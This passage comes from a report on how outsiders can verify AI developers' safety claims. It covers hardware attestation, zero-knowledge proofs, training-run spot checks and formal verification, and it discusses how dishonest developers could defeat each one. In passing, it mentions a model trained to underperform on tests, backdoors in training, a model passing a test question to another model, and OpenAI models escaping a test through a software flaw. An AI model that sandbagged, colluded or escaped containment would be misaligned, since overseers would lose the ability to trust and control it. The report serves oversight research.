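The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated a dishonest developer by altering the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected every alteration. The agent and its guardrail took an average of 34% longer to run in the TEE. Signing added a tenth of a second, and the user's check took about five thousandths of a second.

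The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but only because the basic one was so cheap, at about one cent an hour. The TEE needed a machine with enough memory to hold the whole guardrail and its own operating system. The ratio would probably be much lower for a frontier developer, which needs large machines anyway.

A user can therefore be fairly sure that the guardrail program ran, but that is different from being sure that the response is safe. One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that detects unsafe content. In the researchers' tests, it correctly passed 89% of the safe examples but also passed 46% of the unsafe ones. On the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, a signed pass would support the claim that a message is safe with a weight of only

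(0.89 − 0.46) / (0.89 + 0.46) = 0.32.

A more secure chip would not raise this figure, because the errors come from the guardrail.

A dishonest developer could make the signature even less informative. The guardrail is open source, so the developer can test responses in private until it finds harmful ones that get through, then send those to users with valid signatures. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users in this way. They warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

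The signature also covers only what runs inside the TEE. In the experiments, both Llama Guard and the agent's underlying model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers. The TEE could attest to the program that called Llama Guard, but not to the model that answered. If the outside service had substituted a weaker model, the measurement would not have changed. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

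An attack could also come from inside the TEE. If the developer's agent can run commands there, it might be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions and contain no code of their own.

Proof-of-Guardrail depends on public code, but a frontier developer may want to keep its safety filters secret because publishing them could help attackers. An auditor could instead inspect and test the private filter and publish its fingerprint. Attestation would then show customers that a server is still using the filter the auditor examined. This would help with the problem of audits going out of date, although any change to the filter would require a new fingerprint and perhaps a new audit.

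### Linking a model to its training data

Repeating a training run is expensive, and the same code and data can produce different weights each time, so a verifier can't easily use a second run to confirm how a developer trained a model. The developer therefore needs to make a trustworthy record during training.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept that the Future of Life Institute built with the startup Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have. A TPM records what the machine has loaded, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, but does not isolate a program as a TEE does, so the two can complement each other.

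When the server starts, the TPM stores hashes of the firmware and important system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training instructions, the data and the finished weights, and uses the TPM to produce a certificate that binds them together. Anyone who has the data can hash it and confirm that it matches the data named in the certificate. A developer could use such a certificate to support its claim that it trained a model on data it had filtered for dangerous material. An auditor would still have to examine the data to see whether the filtering had worked.

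AICert was an early prototype. It covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and not the original training. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and only with public data. No third party had audited it, its developers had not tested how well it resisted attack, and Aguirre and Millet give no figure for its overhead.

They also overstate what AICert can do when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. AICert does not yet detect poisoned data or models, as they concede. If the training data contained a backdoor, AICert would only record the data's hash.

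### What the verifier still has to trust

All these systems replace some trust in the developer with trust in other things:

- **The chip maker.** It must keep its signing keys secret and build chips that do the same. Anyone who obtained a key could sign false reports. In both experiments with Nitro Enclaves, the verifier had to trust Amazon, which supplied the TEE and also ran the machines.
- **The firmware.** A flaw in it could let someone interfere with the protected program while the chip went on producing valid signatures. The verifier can reject firmware versions with known flaws, but not flaws that nobody has reported.
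- **Physical custody.** Researchers have shown physical attacks on this kind of hardware, so it matters who can get at the machine.
- **The expected values.** The verifier needs the right fingerprint for the current version of the program. If the company supplies the fingerprint but shows nobody the code, a match reveals very little.

Physical custody is a particular problem for safety claims. Cloud customers usually buy this technology to protect their data from the company that holds the machine. But a developer whose safety claims are being checked may hold the machine itself and have a reason to tamper with it. Renting the machine from an independent cloud company would help, as would inspections.

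*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on hardware from several vendors, so that each verifier can choose which signature to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but the weights less secure, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose them. Hardware can also be slow to repair. Ansari notes that the owner may have to replace a chip if a cryptographic method built into it becomes unsafe.

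Even a perfect chip can attest only to its own machine. A company could run an attested filter on the servers that its customers check and leave the filter off the servers its researchers use. To check a claim about every use of a model, a verifier also needs to know that no copies are running elsewhere.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

Some researchers want AI chips to enforce rules as well as report what they run. In work commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which would monitor everything going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

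A flexHEG could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could use them, and only with certain safeguards in place. It could run a capability test and sign the result, or stop training a model that exceeded a limit. It could support claims about how much computing power a developer had used for training. The owner or a group of governments could set the rules. To keep the rules up to date, the chip might stop working unless it received new firmware every three months or so.

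If a developer had trained a model to underperform, the guarantee processor would have the same difficulty testing it as any other tester. Petrie and colleagues think a flexHEG might be able to verify that the developer had not done this, but expect this to be very hard without revealing private details of the training.

They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider both retrofitting existing hardware and building the functions into new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler measures at the same time. One such measure is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid license to run normally. In a version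 Ansari describes, a chip without a license falls to 1% of its normal performance.

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level measures in April 2026, including these:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| TEEs on AI chips that are secure enough for regulators to rely on | Needs research and development |
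| Chips that count their own calculations | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEGs | Needs research and development |
| Off switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only when several parties approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

The H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because people can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread enough sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

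Location checks are much closer to general use. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther than it is, but not closer.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for US government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs,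 but that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement to start. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in.

Congress is considering a broader requirement in the Chip Security Act. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would not necessarily require signals from the chips, since inspections or "company attestations", in the legal sense,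 could be enough. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. He also objects that the "periodic" inspections the bill calls for, unlike surprise ones, would give smugglers time to move chips.

Location checks are meant to stop chip smuggling. They could support a developer's claim that its chips are in a particular country, but they don't show which models the chips run or how those models were tested.

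### Do frontier developers attest to safety?

The same hardware can support both privacy and safety claims. The measurement shows customers that the server has loaded a program designed to keep their data secret. To support a safety claim, it would show that the server has loaded a particular filter, or a model that has passed a particular test.

The documented example from a frontier developer concerns privacy. In their review of earlier work, Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on confidential inference, which means running a model in a TEE to keep the data and weights secret. They cite no frontier developer that gives outsiders a hardware signature for a safety claim, but they did not survey the companies' products and may have missed an arrangement with a particular customer or regulator. Frontier developers did not build *Attestable Audits*, Proof-of-Guardrail or AICert,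 and none of the three experiments ran a frontier model inside a TEE.

A developer that already offers confidential inference could add its safety filter to the code that the TEE measures. Someone independent would then need to examine the filter and publish the expected fingerprint. Customers would notice any change to the filter, which would strengthen the evidence but could delay an urgent repair.

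## What can cryptographic proofs show?

A verifier who relies on a signature from a chip has to trust the chip and its maker. Cryptographic proofs can support some of the same claims without trusted hardware. The verifier instead has to trust that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve.

### Committing to the weights and the test plan

The hash commitment is the simplest of these tools. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint today, keep the file secret, and show later that the file has not changed.

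Suppose a developer is about to test a new model for dangerous cyber capabilities:

1. It writes a test plan that lists the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as crossing its threshold. It adds a long random number to the plan, so that outsiders can't guess the text and confirm their guess by hashing it.
2. It hashes the plan and the model's weights, and publishes both fingerprints in a dated public log that it cannot edit.
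3. It runs the tests and releases the model.
4. It publishes the plan, including the random number. Anyone can hash the plan and compare the result with the log.

If the developer raised the threshold after seeing the scores, the fingerprints will not match. The weights are harder to check because the developer wants to keep them secret. An auditor or a trusted execution environment (TEE) could hash the files on the company's servers. A zero-knowledge proof could also link the model's answers to the committed weights.

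The commitment does not show that the developer followed the plan. A developer could also log 20 secret plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result, so it should have to reveal every plan it logs. A fingerprint also does not show how much a file has changed. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the fingerprint as completely as retraining it would, so the developer needs a separate commitment for each version it serves.

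For large files, developers can use a Merkle tree. They split the file into pieces, hash each piece, then hash the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To show that a piece belongs to the file, they reveal it and one fingerprint from each level of the tree, or about 20 fingerprints for a million pieces. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a published Merkle root of the weights as the model's identity.

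### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular committed model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model's architecture is public and its weights are secret:

1. The developer and the verifier write the model as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications that turn an input into an output.
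2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The developer runs the model on the user's input and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights satisfy the circuit for that input and answer.
4. The verifier checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

The check can take little computation because of methods such as the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding up its terms. For example, take h(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy. The developer claims that the values of h at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

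- The developer adds up the two values of y and sends what is left, q₁(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
- The verifier picks a random x, say 4, and computes q₁(4) = 23.
- The developer sends q₂(y) = 7y + 8, which should equal h(4, y). The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
- The verifier picks a random y, say 6, and checks that q₂(6) and h(4, 6) are both 50.

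A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false q₁. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line gives the right value for at most one x. In real systems, the verifier picks x from so many numbers that it will almost certainly pick one where the false line gives the wrong value, and a later check will then fail. Each round halves the problem, so 30 rounds cover about a billion terms. For the last check, the verifier needs a value that depends on the secret weights. The developer supplies it, with evidence that it agrees with the commitment.

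Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, consists of sums like this. For the other operations, the proof shows that each input appears with its output in a table of correct values.

Such a proof could expose a company that gives auditors a well-behaved model and customers a different one. It could also have revealed when Fable 5 passed a test question to Opus 4.8. But a valid proof, like a signature from a TEE, does not show that the answer is safe. It covers only one run, unlike a machine-checked logical proof, and it covers a safety filter only if the developer includes the filter in the circuit.

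At least one frontier developer is working on the technique. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system called FlashProve, which would let a model provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

### How close are the proofs to frontier scale?

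Checking a proof takes little computation, but making one takes a great deal. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say that making a proof typically takes 1,000 or more times as much work as the original computation. Sanjaya and colleagues measured the gap for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 generated a response in 94.55 milliseconds, but an earlier system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove the 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

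*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs take so long to generate. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and the chip has to store, commit to and reload them all.

Proofs have become much faster to generate. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proving a GPT-2 inference in 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an older system on the same hardware. *zkGPT* (2025) reports less than 25 seconds. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved whole responses instead of single steps, and a verifier could check each proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. The startup Attestable has reported a proof for the largest model so far.

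| System | Model and number of parameters | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | One processor core |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | 21.8 seconds per inference | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | 174 tokens per minute | Ordinary server |
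| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 86 tokens per minute | Ordinary server |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

The table does not rank the systems, because they ran on different hardware, with different input lengths and levels of security. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites zkPyTorch's 150 seconds per token without mentioning that this was measured on a single processor core.

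Attestable's result would be a huge advance, but the only evidence for it is the company's word. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable called its results "alpha", limited the input to about 16,000 tokens and rounded the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. As of August 12, it had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test, so nobody else could assess the speed or the security.

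Estimates of proving time for long responses also depend on the method. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response, plus 23 days for commitments. This assumes a full proof and a new commitment for every token. But the developer can commit to the weights once, because they do not change between tokens. Newer systems such as DeepProve also check a finished response as a whole. At zkLLM's speed, proving a single pass over a text of that length takes about 13 minutes.

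Even so, frontier models are far larger than anything in the table. Frontier developers mostly keep the sizes of their newest models secret, but the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, 13 times as many as Attestable's example. Provers may run out of memory before they become too slow. When Xia and colleagues tried DeepProve on a model with 7 billion parameters, it failed in every configuration. The volume of text is also an obstacle. An agent that works for hours can produce a million tokens, which would take four days to prove at DeepProve's single-machine speed for GPT-2.

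The model in the proof also differs slightly from the model in use. GPUs calculate with rounded decimals, but most proof systems need whole numbers, so the proof covers a converted copy of the model. Wang found that his conversion had almost no effect on how well several small models predicted text. A developer would have to show that conversion has just as little effect on a frontier model's dangerous capabilities.

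Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the computation by giving up some certainty. The developer commits to every intermediate value in a run. The verifier then picks a random output and traces a random path back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the method reliably detected a substitute model that behaved very differently. However, it reveals some information about the weights, and the formal guarantee does not cover every way of cheating. A TEE also requires much less computation than a full proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip.

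### Proving a test score

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply these proofs to audits in *zkLLMPoT*. The auditor and the developer first agree on how to score the model, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer can't train the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed model earned the score, without showing anyone the weights.

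Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a 512-token test, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Verification takes less than half a second. But these figures are sums of timings for separate operations on made-up data, so they don't show how long a complete proof of a real test would take.

The method suits tests that a formula can score, such as measuring the probability a model assigns to refusing a harmful request. It would be much harder to use for a test in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a computer network, because the proof would also have to cover the network's responses. The method does not show how the developer trained the model, even though its name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training". Liang and colleagues caution against treating the result as a broader guarantee of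 safety or origin.

### Checking a training run

Some claims are about the training itself, for example that a developer removed dangerous biology papers from the data or stayed below a limit on computing power. Proving every step cryptographically would take an enormous amount of computation. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A frontier training run can have millions of steps, each far larger.

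Proof-of-learning relies on spot checks instead. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of the stretches between checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the start of each one and checks whether it produces the next checkpoint.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, extends the idea to large training runs. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the checkpoints and other information needed to repeat the run. AI chips also save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on, and the developer must be able to show which training run each snapshot came from. Verifiers repeat segments of the run on computers that both sides trust, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the raw transcript. The developer has to pause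 training to save the weights, store checkpoints that may each take terabytes, and pay for the repeated computation.

A dishonest developer might invent a plausible series of checkpoints or claim that it used different data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes two defenses. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so it can't search afterward for a seed that makes a forgery work. Second, the verifier checks for the brief improvement a model shows at predicting text it has just seen in training. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data listed in the record, the record is probably false. In the paper's experiments, these procedures caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

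The verifier doesn't need to repeat much of the run. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *s* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. In a run with 100,000 segments, the verifier repeats 0.3% of the work. The developer must commit to all the checkpoints before it learns which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise, it could falsify only the segments that won't be checked.

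Proving only a random sample of answers could reduce the computing needed for proofs of inference. If proving an answer takes 1,000 times as much computing as generating it, proving one answer in every 1,000 would roughly double the computing the company needs. By the same formula, a company that secretly used another model for 1% of its answers would still have a 95% chance of being caught after 300 random checks.

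Spot checks are much weaker against small changes. If 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs to check about 3,000 for the same 95% chance of finding one. If a developer could plant a backdoor in one segment out of 100,000, 300 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

### Missing computation and numerical noise

The formula also holds only if the record covers all the training. A developer could keep an honest transcript of one run while training a more dangerous model on chips the verifier does not know about. It could also train the finished model further after the record ends. Checking more segments would not help, because the unrecorded training is not among them. Shavit therefore proposes tracking who owns AI chips and inspecting a sample of the chips. A commitment to the released weights would at least reveal any later training of that model.

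Numerical differences between machines can make a repeated training run produce different weights, even when the developer is honest. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs do many additions at once and don't always combine them in the same order, and the small differences that result can grow over thousands of training steps.

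The verifier can allow for small differences when it repeats a segment, but a dishonest developer might hide changes within that margin. If repeating a false segment exposes it only half the time, the chance that 300 checks will catch a developer with 1% false segments falls from 95% to about 78%.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a system that addresses both problems. The developer commits in advance to its data, starting weights and architecture, and publishes fingerprints of intermediate results as training proceeds. An auditor can challenge any step, and the developer must then prove that the plan it committed to produced those results. The developer also makes its GPUs calculate in a fixed order, so repeating a step gives exactly the same numbers. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, this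 slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%.

Without an outside record, a developer could still publish consistent fingerprints for computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want auditors to install devices that record the traffic between servers. These devices would not record traffic between GPUs inside a server or detect a separate data center.

They estimate that the system would add about $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, until about mid-2029. They have not built the whole system and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the system would miss much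 of the training that gives recent models their abilities.

### What if the mathematics fails?

All this evidence depends on mathematical assumptions. A hash commitment is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. The security of many zero-knowledge systems, including those of Wang and of Liang and colleagues, also depends on nobody being able to efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to work out how many times someone has repeated a certain mathematical operation. A large quantum computer could solve it, and Wang acknowledges that his system would not be secure against one.

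Such assumptions can also fail without a quantum computer. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. On December 2, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies joined, had urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

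Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the proof systems described here. But Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses "have always existed", so a method can be broken for years before the public finds out. This matters for safety evidence, which a court or regulator may need long after a model's release. If someone breaks the method behind a commitment, a dishonest developer could claim it had committed to different weights, or forge a proof for a test it never ran. A dated copy held by an independent party would still help only if nobody could have broken the method by that date.

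Long-lived evidence needs algorithms that can be replaced. Each record should state which algorithm it uses, and a developer could make two commitments that depend on unrelated mathematics. When a method begins to look weak, the developer should commit to the same files again with a newer one while the old commitment is still trustworthy, which requires keeping the original weights. Computing a new hash takes little computation, but a commitment that supports zero-knowledge proofs takes more. Liang and colleagues needed about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a 405-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours on the same GPU, if it had enough memory.

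NIST's standards cover digital signatures and the exchange of encryption keys but not zero-knowledge proofs, so moving to them will not replace the proof systems. Proof systems that use only hashes are a plausible alternative. Xia and colleagues tested one on a single block of a language model. Its proof was about seven times larger than those of the systems based on discrete logarithms, but took about a third less time to make. They found no publicly available system of this kind that could prove a whole large language model.

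## What can formal proof show?

A formal proof can cover every input a program could receive, while a zero-knowledge proof covers a single run. Engineers have proven important properties of ordinary software, and AI has recently made this much cheaper. Proofs about the behavior of AI models are still limited to fairly small networks and simple properties.

### A small example

Suppose an engineer wants to prove the earlier claim that a program cannot release a model's weights without two approvals. The engineer begins by describing the program in a formal language. Engineers call this description a model of the system, though it has nothing to do with AI models. In this example, the program keeps a list of approvals, which starts empty, and a marker for whether it has released the weights, which starts at "no". It accepts two commands:

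- *Approve* adds an entry with the employee's name to the list.
- *Release* changes the marker to "yes" if the list has at least two entries, and otherwise does nothing.

The specification is that whenever the marker is at "yes", the list has at least two entries. The engineer proves it by showing that it holds at the start and that neither command can make it false:

1. At the start the marker is at "no", so the specification holds.
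2. *Approve* only makes the list longer, so it can't break the specification.
3. *Release* changes the marker only if the list already has two entries, so it can't break the specification either.

The specification therefore holds after any sequence of commands. Testing every sequence would be impossible, since 200 employees could produce about 10²³ sequences of just ten approvals.

A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq verifies every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI system can safely write the proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

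The checker would accept this proof, but one manager could still approve twice and release the weights alone. The specification counts entries, but the company wanted two different people to approve. Engineers use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a specification requires and what people want. The gap here is easy to fix, but somebody has to notice it first.

### Proofs about ordinary software

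The best-known proven program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Its machine-checked proof shows that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, which is a rate of about two lines of code verified per expert per working day.

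Few companies would pay for that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a much cheaper approach, developed with a company called Theorem. Anthropic's Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications that require the library to handle every input under 64 MB without crashing, not just the inputs a test tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety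 error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as it does in the researchers' model. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the proofs do not cover problems with multiple threads, code loaded while the program runs, or faults in real hardware. A library could also return a wrong answer without crashing and still meet the specification.

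Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including vulnerabilities that could let an input overwrite memory. It had to repair some libraries before completing their proofs, so those proofs do not apply to the older versions that many people may still be running.

Google DeepMind has proven more ambitious properties of a single system. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) studied the main implementation of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messaging. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. The checker verifies the proof, but people still have to judge whether the specifications and descriptions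 are right. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

Both projects proved properties of compiled machine code instead of source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Leip's team has published a similar proof for a Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V ones.

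Proofs about compiled code also work well with hardware attestation, because the proof and the chip's signature can refer to exactly the same file.

### How can a proven program still fail?

A proof may leave out something the program depends on, and an attacker needs only one weak part. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a data compression program that had been proven correct in Lean. The attempt uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the proven code. Both bugs they did find were in parts the proofs did not cover.

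The model of the system may also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database. Claude produced essentially a textbook description of the algorithm Etcd uses, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. In such tests, leading AI systems almost always wrote grammatically correct models, but the models scored only about 46% for matching the real program.

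Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, show how to reduce this risk. They had AI agents translate the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work. One function counts the numbers in a range. For example, a range that starts at 1, stops before 10 and goes up in steps of 3 contains three numbers (1, 4 and 7). Every proof about this function assumes that the step is not zero, so none covers a call with a step of zero. Andrews and Zhang state this assumption beside the code, where readers can find it. The project has covered about 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports.

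The specification gap becomes harder to spot when AI writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. An AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system specified that *x* must be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of the Lean statements an AI agent produced compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

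Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but these figures come from academic studies. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead list which properties are proven and what the proof assumes. A developer that advertises a proven safeguard would need to publish both for the claim to mean much.

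### Which safety commitments could a proof support?

Proofs are most useful for commitments that depend on the ordinary software around an AI model.

| Part of the commitment | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | The access program never releases the weights without approval from two different people | Backup copies, stolen passwords, and two people who collude |
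| Isolation of test environments | The isolation software lets through only permitted network requests | Hardware flaws, and permitted requests that turn out to be dangerous |
| Filtering of outputs | Every response passes through the filter before a user receives it | Whether the filter recognizes dangerous content |
| Record-keeping | The program records each action before carrying it out and never changes the record | Whether anyone reads the record |

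The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters what such a proof covers. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in the service for fetching software. A proof that assumed this service was secure would have missed the flaw. A proof that included the service might have exposed it, depending on the kind of flaw. No proof about the software would have stopped the staff on call from letting the test continue after the alarm.

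The projects at Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern widely used public software, not the programs that guard the companies' model weights or isolate their tests. A similar proof for those programs would not require a company to publish its code. An auditor could read the specification and run the proof checker on the company's premises, then publish the program's fingerprint for hardware attestation.

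### Proving properties of a neural network

Programmers write ordinary code with reasons in mind, and a proof can follow those reasons. A neural network's behavior comes from numbers learned in training, and nobody wrote down why each number has its value. Researchers can still prove some properties by calculating the range of outputs a network could produce.

Most of these proofs concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For example, take a tiny network that looks at two pixels with brightness *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. It calculates

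h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a − b), y = h₁ − h₂,

and reports a stop sign if *y* is above 0.45. For these two pixels, *y* is 0.8. To prove that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, a program pushes the possible ranges through the network one layer at a time:

- *a* is between 0.5 and 0.7, and *b* is between 0.3 and 0.5.
- *h₁* is therefore between 0.8 and 1.2, and *h₂* is between 0 and 0.4.
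- *y* is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

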